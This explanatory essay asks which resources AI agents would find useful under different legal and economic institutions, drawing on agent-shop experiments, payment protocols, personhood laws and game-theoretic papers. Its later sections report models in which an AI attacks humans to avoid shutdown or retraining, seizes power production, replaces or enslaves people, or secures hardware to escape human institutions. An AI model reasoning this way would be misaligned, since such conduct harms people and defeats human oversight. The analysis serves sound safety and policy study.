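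In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message, while people from the testing company Andon Labs filled the shelves. Its task was to "generate profits", but it lost money. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and gave some goods away. It also offered a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers.

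Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did better later in the year, with newer models, better tools and branches in New York and London, and rarely had a week with a loss. Requiring the model to research prices before quoting them helped considerably. Anthropic also added a second model as chief executive, and the number of discounts fell by about 80%. But the second model approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds.

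Project Vend tests how well a model can earn money. Its designers made profit the goal, so the project doesn't show whether a model would choose to earn money or learn for itself that money is useful. The shop's losses show that an instruction to earn money can compete with a model's other training. Anthropic suspects that the models made bad deals because their training to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. The first shopkeeper also showed signs of imitating people, at one point announcing that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer.

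Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with models on both sides. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy or sell. Separate copies of the model, each with $100 to spend, then bargained for them. The copies made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking anyone for approval, and the employees exchanged the actual goods afterwards. Anthropic also ran versions in which some people had a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than the weaker one did. The median price was $12.

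These agents were following instructions as well. One bought 19 ping-pong balls as a gift to itself, but only because the employee it represented had told it to choose something. Another invented a story about moving into a new home, and Anthropic suspects it was playing a human on the internet. One employee asked for a friendly negotiator because the other traders were coworkers, so the employee's reputation was at stake, not the agent's.

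*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft, provides a simulated market for larger experiments of this sort. Agents acting for customers and businesses search, ask questions, negotiate and pay. It measures how much customers and businesses gain and how easily others can manipulate the agents. The agents are assigned to buy and sell, so their use of money doesn't show whether they would have adopted it for some other goal. Project Deal has the same limitation. It also varied the model within the same market, whereas a test of institutions would vary the market and keep the model the same.

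### When a balance stops mattering

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) come closer to such a test. They ran 24 separate simulated worlds for up to 25 days, each with six agents based on a GPT or DeepSeek language model. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day plus 0.08 for every use of its model, and dropped out when it had none left. Solving one of the day's three cybersecurity puzzles earned 14, 22 or 34 units. An agent without work or gifts would run out within 13 days. Agents could talk, vote and give each other energy, but nobody told them how to trade or whom to help.

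Agents made 86 transfers of energy in the 12 main worlds, but none in two of those worlds. Thirty-four transfers went to agents that would otherwise have had too little energy to cover the next day's charge, and 30 of those recipients were still active after it.

Zhang and Shang then changed one feature at a time, using four worlds for each change. Removing the instruction to survive made little difference to transfers, which suggests that agents were not sharing energy merely because they had been told to survive. Replacing political words with neutral symbols also made little difference. But when energy no longer affected how long an agent could continue, transfers fell to 1, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where it did. These agents could still see their balances and give energy away.

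This is the best evidence here that language-model agents respond to what a resource does and not just to its name. But nearly all of the fall came from the GPT worlds. Agents in the worlds where energy did nothing also kept competing for puzzles whose only reward was energy, making 36 promises about who would get the work and contesting 89 elections. Usefulness doesn't explain this unless they valued solving puzzles for its own sake. Perhaps their training had made them eager to complete tasks, or they were imitating human candidates.

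Zhang and Shang also varied the power of an elected office. In six worlds the winner decided who got the puzzles, and in another six the computer assigned them at random after the same kind of election. In the first group, agents made ten promises of work and kept four. In three cases an agent got work in return for a vote. None of this happened in the second group, where the winner had no work to give. The agents evidently understood which office was valuable. Zhang and Shang also counted agents that admitted a failure and stood aside at the next election, but this does not show that a bad reputation harmed them.

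Energy in these worlds is more like food than fiat money, because agents use it up to keep going. Six agents who talk every day can also remember who helped them, so they have less need for a token. Larger groups would need some way to agree on a token. Zhang and Shang cite experiments by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) in which populations of language models formed shared conventions and collective biases. Money requires a shared convention, but agents that can form one may still have no use for money.

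### Changing the institutions and nothing else

A more direct test would give each agent a randomly chosen good to obtain and never mention money. Some agents would start with tokens with a meaningless name and no use. The researchers would program a share of sellers to accept the tokens, and vary that share between worlds while keeping the models, instructions and goals the same. The search model predicts that the other agents will take tokens only when acceptance is above a threshold. The three explanations predict different responses to other changes.

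| Change | If agents are following instructions | If they are imitating people | If they find money useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an instruction to earn money | They stop collecting it | They carry on | They carry on |
| Replace the word "dollars" with a meaningless name | They carry on | They collect less | They carry on once they learn what it buys |
| Make every seller refuse it | They carry on | They carry on, at least for a while | They stop |

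Researchers could also greatly increase the supply of tokens, as Bigoni and colleagues did with students, or publish a record of each agent's past conduct. A public record should make tokens less useful and a good reputation more useful.

Even this test might not show whether a language model is responding to a token's usefulness or imitating people, because people have written a great deal about worthless currencies. A model that stopped accepting tokens that others refused could be copying what people do in those accounts. A better test would use an institution that people seldom write about, such as a shop that serves the customers with the best ratings last. If agents first sought good ratings and then learned to seek bad ones, they would be responding to the effect of ratings in that shop.

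## What can money and reputation get an AI agent today?

In the United States and the European Union in late 2026, an AI system can spend money, but only a person or an organisation can own money. This applies to AI agents that buy things from ordinary shops and to the copies of Claude that traded in Anthropic's office market, which each had $100 to spend.

### Ownership, accounts and contracts

*Legal standing* means recognition by law as someone who can own property, make contracts and sue. People and companies have it, which is why a company can have a bank account. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that AI systems do not have it under American law. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* describes the same position in Europe, where lawyers turn instead to the law of agency, under which one party acts for another. So an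 AI system can't own property or hold a bank account in its own name in either place.

An AI agent can still help make a binding contract. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract doesn't fail merely because "electronic agents" took part in forming it, so long as their actions are legally attributable to the person it binds. Under Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what the agents were doing. But the contract binds the people or companies behind them. If an ornithologist's shopping agent orders a tripod from a shop's sales agent, the ornithologist owes the price and the shop owes the tripod.

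UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024 for countries to copy. Its guide calls automated systems "tools with no independent will or legal personality". Under the model law, the parties can agree on how to decide whose actions the system's actions are. If they haven't, an action counts as that of the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was a surprise.

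An optional article covers the most unexpected orders, such as the agent ordering 400 tripods. Unless the parties had agreed otherwise, the shop couldn't rely on that order if the ornithologist could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

Under these rules, it is easier to establish who is behind an order than what that person agreed to. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* points out that consent may be spread across the user's first instruction, the agent's settings, the website's permissions, the shop's terms and the payment. A court may have to decide which of these counted as consent.

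### Laws against AI personhood

Legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills since 2022 to rule out legal personhood for AI, and four of the bills have become law. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and the environment. North Dakota followed in 2023. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to recognise AI, plants, weather or astronomical objects as legal persons. Tennessee's law, which FastDemocracy dates to April 2026, excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in the state's code.

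Newer bills are more specific about money. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would bar AI systems from owning or controlling property, including financial accounts and digital assets. Any assets associated with a system would belong to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The Missouri House of Representatives has considered a similar bill. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026), but AI Frontiers did not include it among the four bills it counted as law in September. That month a Kentucky legislator announced another bill, which would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

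According to AI Frontiers, the enacted laws will probably have little immediate effect, because AI systems had no rights to lose. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood later. They also leave open whether AI agents could run a company, which is a legal person and can own things. The Ohio and Missouri bills would close that gap by voiding any appointment of an AI system as a director, officer or manager. Running a company could matter more than owning property. Musk controls SpaceX with a claim on less than half of its profits, and an AI manager that directed a company's spending would likewise be able to use the company's money without owning it.

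### Buying a tripod

In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, a shared set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents. More than 60 partners joined at launch, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*. Existing payment systems are designed for human buyers, so they have no good way to check whether an agent has permission to spend.

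AP2 uses *mandates*, digitally signed records that show whether anyone has altered them. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a checkout mandate for what the agent is buying and a linked payment mandate for paying. Each can be open, setting limits for a purchase not yet chosen, or closed, covering a particular purchase.

Suppose the ornithologist wants a tripod for at most $200 and will be out in the marshes when the agent finds one. With a debit card, the purchase would go roughly like this:

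1. The ornithologist already has a bank account. The bank checked their identity before opening it, as American and European law requires.
2. The ornithologist authorises the purchase by signing open mandates that describe the tripod and set the $200 limit.
3. The agent compares shops and settles on a tripod for $180. The closed checkout mandate records the exact item and price, and the shop receives it. The closed payment mandate covers the $180.
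4. The shop and the payment companies check the mandates. The bank then moves $180 from the ornithologist's account to the shop's, and the ornithologist has receipts for the order and the payment.

A buyer who is present can approve the final basket directly. According to PayPal, which uses terms from an earlier version of AP2, the shop then signs the basket to guarantee delivery, and the buyer signs to accept it.

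The bank checks the ornithologist's identity. The agent needs proof of its authority, but it doesn't need to be a legal person, and it never has money of its own. The mandate buys one tripod and nothing else. If an agent wanted computing time for some goal of its own, the mandate would be as useless as the coins were in the third town, where nobody accepted them.

### Who pays when something goes wrong?

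AP2's designers describe the signed records as evidence that helps payment networks establish who is liable for a loss. AP2 itself does not determine liability. If the ornithologist denies having wanted a tripod, the shop can produce the mandate. The same record shows that the agent broke the limit if it paid $250.

Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive* quotes an earlier version of the specification, which would normally make the user, the merchant or the card issuer liable. An AI agent would be liable only if an important decision it made turned out to be wrong. The earlier version's examples included a shop that fails to deliver, a thief who takes over an account, and an agent that picks the wrong item with or without the buyer's approval.

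An agent that owns nothing can't pay compensation, so in practice a company or person responsible for it would have to pay. It may not be obvious which company that is. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that one firm may provide the agent while another provides the underlying model, and the two can have different obligations.

European consumer law may add more. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the existing directive on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The proposal covers AI shopping agents, among other subjects, Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments have taken a position on it yet.

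### Money that needs no account

A program can pay someone in a cryptocurrency such as bitcoin without having a bank account or any legal standing. Whoever has the *private key*, a long secret number, can use it to sign a payment. The network checks the signature and the balance but doesn't require a name.

The program still wouldn't legally own the coins. If a seller took them and sent nothing, the program could not sue. Under the Ohio bill, the coins would belong to the person responsible for the program.

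Many sellers also want to know who is paying. Businesses that exchange cryptocurrency for dollars or euros generally have to identify their customers, much as banks do. A landlord needs a tenant who can sign a lease, and a company renting out large amounts of computing power usually wants a customer it can bill and, if necessary, sue. Unlike in the three towns, a seller may accept a coin from an identified person and refuse an identical one from someone else, so the acceptance probability depends on the holder as well as the money.

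Suppose an identified buyer can choose among a hundred things and an unidentified buyer can choose among only ten of them. By the earlier formula, which weights all goods equally, the average gain from having money falls only from 0.49 to 0.42. But if the missing ninety include premises, insurance and large-scale computing, the unidentified buyer cannot buy the things that would help most in getting everything else.

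Payment protocols may bring the two kinds of money closer together. Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* lists them alongside cards and bank transfers as ways to pay for an agent's purchases, but AP2's own documentation still lists digital currencies as a planned feature. If a stablecoin payment came with a mandate, the seller could see who had authorised the payment, which the coin alone does not show.

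### Chips that need a licence

Some things are unavailable even to a rich customer whose identity is certain. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits who can use advanced computer chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

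"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that share work as one system count together, and the rule still applies if a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive. Anyone already supplying such customers above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

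The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule says the rule is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). A Chinese company can still rent computing power below the threshold, but above it the company needs a licence, which officials can refuse however much it offers to pay. Its position is a little like that of the Soviet family with 2,000 roubles, although the obstacle is the buyer's nationality rather than an empty shop.

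The rule would restrict an AI agent ordering for a Chinese company just as it restricts a human employee, but it would not restrict an agent working for an American company. Computing power is one of the resources that Omohundro's chess-playing robot was supposed to want whatever its surroundings. If the robot had to rent computing power, its access could depend as much on where its owner is based as on how much money the owner has.

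### Trust, ratings and permissions

People decide how far to rely on an AI agent, even though it doesn't have rank in the way a knight or a village elder does. A user who trusts an agent may follow its advice without checking it, or raise its spending limit from $200 to $500. Ratings and test scores help strangers make similar decisions. The agent's *operator*, the person or company that deploys it, can also give it permissions, for example to read a mailbox or spend from an account. Permissions resemble formal office more than prestige, because they work whether or not anyone admires the agent, and the operator can withdraw them.

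Businesses may soon write such permissions into their contracts with each other. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of terms that let two firms list the AI systems allowed to make contracts for them. The firms can instead set technical or functional requirements, or allow any suitable system. A firm that used an unlisted system could be in breach of contract or have to compensate the other for its losses, depending on which option the firms chose. The European Commission is also preparing its own model terms.

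A listed system can enter negotiations that others can't, which is the kind of advantage that status brings. A system gets onto a list of names because somebody has come to trust it in particular, but any system that meets a list of requirements qualifies, even if nobody has heard of it.

It is also less clear who has the reputation when the worker is an AI agent rather than a person. An optician has one body and one name, so careful work, loyal customers and a good credit record all belong to the same individual, while with an AI agent they usually belong to different things.

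| Form of reputation | What it usually attaches to | What happens when a new model takes over |
|---|---|---|
| A user's trust | The product's name | It may carry over, deserved or not |
| Test scores | A version of the model | The new version needs its own |
| Customer ratings | The seller's account | They stay with the account |
| Permissions | A particular deployment of the agent | The operator decides |
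| Credit and legal record | A company or person | They stay with the company or person |

Anthropic's office shop changed models during 2025 but kept its customers, so any goodwill the first model had earned would have gone to its successor. In the office market, copies of the same model had separate budgets.

This affects whether an agent has any reason to protect its reputation. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model deal with customers, and one cheats. If customers respond by trusting all the copies a little less, and each copy cares only about its own dealings, the one that cheated bears one ten-thousandth of the damage. Similarly, the small government in Ritter's model prints too many notes because others bear most of the cost. A copy that runs for a single afternoon has even less to lose. If the copies all share a final goal, each has a reason to count the harm to the others, but nobody can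 assume that they do share one.

The company that sells the model bears much more of the damage, since it loses customers and may have to pay compensation. It therefore has a strong reason to watch what the copies do, even if the copies gain nothing from a good reputation.

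## Which resources would an AI agent find useful under different institutions?

Suppose an AI agent has a final goal that will take decades to achieve, and nobody else knows what the goal is. It might be to find as many prime numbers as possible or to protect one particular marsh. The agent can plan ahead and anticipate how others will respond. To achieve either goal, it has to keep running and get things done among people and machines with other goals. Even if its goal stayed the same, it would need different resources depending on who may own property, who enforces promises and who could stop it.

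### Acting through an owner

An agent that belongs to a company can use money only within the limits the company sets. The company's trust is more useful to it, because trust brings bigger budgets, more computing time and less supervision. The agent can also use the company's legal standing by ordering goods in the company's name. It has little separate need for electricity, since whoever supplies the computing pays the electricity bill. Physical control of its own hardware would protect it from being switched off, but it would probably lose the company's trust if it tried to get that control.

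Trust is worth less to an agent that expects its owner to replace it soon. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that ownership makes early replacement likely, because a company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would do better with one that shares 80%. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) models the resulting incentives as a game in which "attack" means anything that permanently disempowers the other side, including shutdown or retraining.

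| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI and the humans each get more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each have gotten 3,000 from peace. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters. Salib and Goldstein apply the game to AI of moderate power, which is too strong for people to control reliably but not strong enough to be sure of winning.

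A weaker agent also has to consider how likely it is to lose. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, compares the expected utility of cooperation with that of aggression, which may succeed or fail. If cooperating is worth C, winning S and losing F, an agent that would win with probability p does better to attack only when

p > (C − F)/(S − F).

Suppose an AI agent values successful aggression at 100, failed aggression at 0 and cooperation at 60. Aggression is worthwhile only if its chance of success is better than 60%. But if the agent's owner is about to delete it, cooperating is little better than losing, so even a small chance of winning is enough. Salib and Goldstein conclude that threats can't deter such an AI, because it has nothing to lose. Shulman suggests building systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, and making credible commitments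 that narrow the gap between cooperation and successful aggression. If this raised the value of cooperation to 95, the agent would need a better than 95% chance of success.

### Holding property and making contracts

Salib and Goldstein propose giving moderately powerful AIs three kinds of rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to hold property and to sue those who harm them. These rights depend on each other. An AI agent gains little from a contract if anyone may confiscate its earnings, or from owning property if anyone may destroy the agent itself.

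Money would become much more useful to an agent with these rights. It could rent premises, take out insurance, or pay for ten years of computing in advance and sue if the supplier stopped delivering. Others could sue the agent too, which would help it because sellers can rely on the promises of a buyer with something to lose. It would need its reputation less, since courts let strangers trade without knowing much about each other. However, there would still be some things it could not buy. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI a right to improve itself, to copy itself without oversight or to keep its activities private, and the prime-number agent might most want more copies of itself.

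The two also expect these rights to make cooperation worthwhile. They add small trades to their game. Each trade brings both sides 3 if they keep their promises, and the courts remove the gain from cheating. An attack can still bring 5,000, but it ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more from cooperating than it could from an attack.

This calculation treats distant gains as equal to immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades are needed, but if the discounting is steep enough, no number of trades is enough. If each trade counts for a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An agent that trades once a day would therefore have to discount the future by less than about 20% a year, and one that trades once a month by less than about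 0.7%. The case for rights is much stronger if trade is frequent or each deal is large.

Even when trade is worth more than victory, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, as Salib and Goldstein point out. Suppose lasting cooperation is worth V to each side. A side that expects the other to cooperate with probability p does better to cooperate when

p ≥ 1,000/(V − 4,000).

If V is 6,000, it needs to think cooperation is at least 50% likely, and if V is 14,000, 10% is enough. Each side cooperates because it expects the other to, much as a seller takes a coin because they expect others to accept it. Salib and Goldstein think that a law granting rights would help create this expectation.

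Some evidence from humans suggests that trade promotes peace. In one experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. These findings may not apply to AI agents, because humans cannot copy themselves or double their strength in a year.

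If one side is rapidly growing stronger, a bargain that suits both sides today can break down. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, names this as one of three likely causes of war between AI and humanity. Suppose the two sides are dividing resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 20. If people have a 70% chance of winning now, they can expect 0.7 × 80 = 56 from fighting. If the AI will have a 70% chance next year, it can then refuse any division that gives it less than 56, which leaves people with 44 at most. Unless the AI can bind itself not to use its future strength, people do better to fight now. Buying more computing power could therefore leave an agent worse off if others see the purchase and feel threatened. Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities, and such a cap might make the rest of the agent's property safer.

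Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI of moderate power might use its earnings to become strong enough to win outright. They reply that such an AI would attack anyway if it had no rights, so granting rights is more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. This conclusion follows from the payoffs they chose. If people could avoid the conflict another way, such as by not building AI that strong, rights could make things worse.

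### Trading with other AI agents

If the agent trades mostly with other AI agents, nearly all of them will want computing time, so it could serve as money. A seller who failed to pass it on could use it, and in the search model even a small use of this kind rules out the outcome in which everyone refuses a coin. But an unused hour on a chip is lost, so the agent couldn't save computing time as it saves dollars. It could save promises of future computing time, though these would be only as reliable as the data centre that issued them. Dollars would also stay useful as long as people own the data centres and power stations.

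Reputation might serve many of the same purposes as money, since software agents could easily keep and share a record of who has helped whom. But the record has to be tied to an identity that a cheat can't discard. If an agent can freely start again under a new name, a clean record isn't evidence of honesty, and other agents will want payment first.

AI agents might also build institutions without human help. Goldstein suggests that they could make joint decisions by online polling, pool funds in digital currencies and punish rule-breakers with cyberattacks. Later they might pay for a common defence and collect taxes. Allies would then be very useful, especially copies with the same final goal, which would help without pay. An agent would seldom need a human court to settle disputes within the group, but it would still need legal standing, or a human go-between, to buy land or electricity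 from people. This is speculation about future systems, but it suggests that an agent could find money useful even if no human state supported it.

### Where enforcement is weak

A right to sue is of little use if nobody enforces court orders. Money can survive in such places, as it did in northern Iraq and Somalia, but a seller may take it and deliver nothing, and a rich agent attracts thieves. The agent would benefit more from allies who would defend it, a reputation for keeping its word, and hardware it could guard, perhaps including an on-site generator, than from money.

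Economists who study societies without states have found that cooperation often survives there. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson argued that neighbours in close-knit communities settle disputes largely by informal norms. Salib and Goldstein reply that this works where the same people keep meeting, whereas an economy of AI agents would be vast and impersonal. The experiments with students support their reply, because students helped each other without tokens less often as groups grew.

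Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies the economists' reasoning to an AI too strong for anyone to punish. Suppose such an AI can take whatever the people near it produce, but they can move to the territory of a rival AI. If it takes everything, it gets S once and only s in each later period, because productive people leave. If it takes a moderate share, it gets T every period. With a weight of δ on the next period, restraint pays when

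δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, δ must be at least 2/3. This AI can take what it wants, so it has no use for money. But reputation is useful to it, because people will stay only if they expect it to keep taking a moderate share.

Money becomes useful to an AI again when it wants something that doesn't exist yet. In another of Thompson's cases, a strong AI has only one chance to take anything, so people produce just enough to live on. That leaves almost nothing to steal, and an AI that wants more has to pay in advance. The idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits and traders in west central Africa before colonial rule. If the AI values the goods at 50 and spending its time elsewhere at 20, it will pay in advance as long as it gives later delivery a weight of at least 20/50, or 0.4.

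These arguments show that strength alone need not lead to plunder, but an AI could refrain from plunder and still enslave people. Thompson adds that an AI that enslaved people would still feed, heal and educate them if this raised their output.

### Facing no rival

Thompson uses the same inequality for a single AI that nobody can resist or escape. If the AI takes everything today, people have little reason to produce tomorrow, so a patient AI will tax them instead. The economist Mancur Olson made the same argument about autocrats who expect to stay in power. Thompson thinks an AI would probably be patient, because software has no natural lifespan.

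The argument assumes that the AI can't get more from people's land, energy and materials by using them itself. Suppose it can pay a one-off cost K to replace people with machines, which then yield R per period where taxing people yields T. Replacement pays if

(R − T)/(1 − δ) > K.

Suppose an AI collects 40 per period by taxing people (T), could earn 45 per period from machines (R), and would have to spend 200 to replace the people with machines (K). If its discount factor δ is 0.9, the machines' extra income is worth 50 in total, which is less than 200, so the AI keeps taxing people. If δ is 0.99, the extra income is worth 500, so the AI replaces them. A more patient AI therefore has more reason to replace people, whereas in Thompson's model patience protects them.

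Whether people stay worth hiring may depend on what the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI far better than people at every task could still gain by hiring them if their work freed something it needed more. Suppose a robot repairing a server uses one hour of chip time and 2 units of energy, while a person doing the same job uses no chip time but needs 20 units of energy to live. Hiring the person saves an hour of chip time but uses 18 more units of energy, which may be worthwhile for an AI short of chips but not for one short of energy.

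| | Cost of the robot | Cost of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Chips scarce (chip-hour worth 100, unit of energy worth 1) | 102 | 20 |
| Energy scarce (chip-hour worth 1, unit of energy worth 100) | 201 | 2,000 |

An AI short of chips would hire people. But if energy is the scarce resource, Salib and Goldstein write, the AI has an incentive to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark".

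They concede that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to trade. Goldstein compares such an AI to a person stepping on an anthill, because the stronger side loses less in a conflict as the gap in power widens. This is a convincing limit on the proposal for rights. A contract restrains an agent that could lose something by breaking it, and an agent without rivals could lose only what people would otherwise have made for it. It would still have uses for matter, energy and computation, as Bostrom argues, but it would need physical control of them more than anyone's permission.

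### Would money keep its value after AI replaces most labour?

People who own money and property today face a similar uncertainty. OpenAI used to warn investors that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. heise online's *Investments are donations* reported that OpenAI posted the warning on its website and advised investors to think of their money as a donation. NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* reported that the warning was still there when investors were valuing the company at $300 billion.

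The warning no longer appears on OpenAI's *Our structure* page. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, all shareholders have owned ordinary stock. The nonprofit foundation that controls the company will receive many more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That promise would be pointless if everyone expected shares to be worthless by 2040. But the warning may have disappeared because it described a company structure that no longer exists.

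Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that ownership will matter more than ever. In the past, when there were too few workers to use all the hammers, hammers lost value and labour gained it. If machines can do the work, this no longer limits the growth of fortunes. Two equal fortunes that grow at 5% and 4% a year differ by a factor of 2.6 after a century. Patel's summary of the essay describes a future with the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors "controlling all the galaxies". Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises and answers a different essay, which predicts that inequality will stop changing. If AI does all the work and gives everyone equally good investment advice, all fortunes grow at the same rate and nobody can work their way up.

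In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) separates two of Trammell and Patel's claims: that labour's share of income will fall to zero, and that little except a worldwide tax on capital could then keep inequality from becoming extreme. He also lists questions that recur in the argument, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays taxes. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the assumptions in debates like this one are often unstated and sometimes absurd. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* is more hopeful about people who make content for others, though it admits this might be wishful thinking. If audiences keep paying for work because a person did it, labour will keep some income however good the machines are.

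OpenAI's old warning and Trammell and Patel's forecast are compatible, because a currency could fail while data centres kept earning for their owners in some other money. But the forecast of ever-growing fortunes depends on institutions at least as much as on technology, since the owner of a data centre gets those earnings only if the AI that runs it hands them over or somebody can make it do so. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare ways to share out the gains but set aside how the state would raise the revenue. A state too weak to tax companies run by AI would probably also be too weak to protect their shareholders.

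If anyone can run another copy of a similar model, competition pushes the price of an AI agent's work down towards the cost of chips and electricity. Money would be as useful as before to an agent with property rights, but much harder to earn by working, so the agent would do better to own chips or power stations.

### Predicting what the agent will seek

An agent that works for its owner's trust and ignores money might pursue money if it had a bank account. An agent that has saved dollars for years may start buying generators when the courts stop working. In both cases, its final goal may stay the same. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) want to use the way incentives depend on institutions to make agents safer, by designing rewards and sanctions that make following the rules an agent's best response. This can work only while the agent can't evade or abolish the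 sanctions.

An agent that relies on an institution also has a reason to protect it. For example, an agent with $10 million in a bank could lose it all if banks fail. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the host sums up Assadi's case by calling property rights a stable coordination mechanism. On this view, an AI that took people's property would risk weakening the property rights that protect its own.

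Property rules can protect some owners and not others. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted merchants of Jewish descent and took everything its victims owned. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, because they couldn't recover a loan from someone in prison. Trade suffered, yet the king and the nobility could do little to stop the seizures. AI agents might tolerate the seizure of human property in the same way, if they were confident that nobody would seize theirs.

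An agent's interest in protecting banks and courts would shrink as it converted money into things it could control itself. If it spent $9 million of its $10 million on chips and a generator at a guarded site, it would lose only the remaining $1 million in a banking collapse and have some trouble getting spare parts. Such purchases could be a sign that the agent was preparing to do without these institutions, but ordinary data centres buy generators too. An agent that somebody owns has the most reason to replace the rules, since it gains the least from them. It might argue for legal standing, or try to move its business to a market that other AI agents run.

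The table rates how much each resource would help a moderately strong agent pursue a wide range of long-term goals. The last column instead assumes an agent that nobody can resist. An asterisk marks entries based on arrangements that exist in late 2026. The other entries are inferences from models and arguments, since nobody has observed such an agent in these settings.

| Resource | Acting through an owner | Property and contract rights | Trading with AI agents | Weak enforcement | No rival |
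|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Low beyond the owner's limits* | High | High if agents share a currency | Medium, with a risk of theft | Almost none |
| Reputation | High, as the owner's trust* | Medium | High if names are hard to discard | High | Low |
| Legal standing | Only the owner's is available* | High | Medium, for dealing with people | Low | None |
| Allies | Low to medium | Medium | High | High | Almost none |
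| Computation | High, on the owner's terms* | High | High, and may serve as money | High if guarded | High |
| Energy | Low, since the supplier pays for it* | Medium | Medium to high | High | High |
| Physical control | Dangerous to seek | Medium | Medium | High | High |
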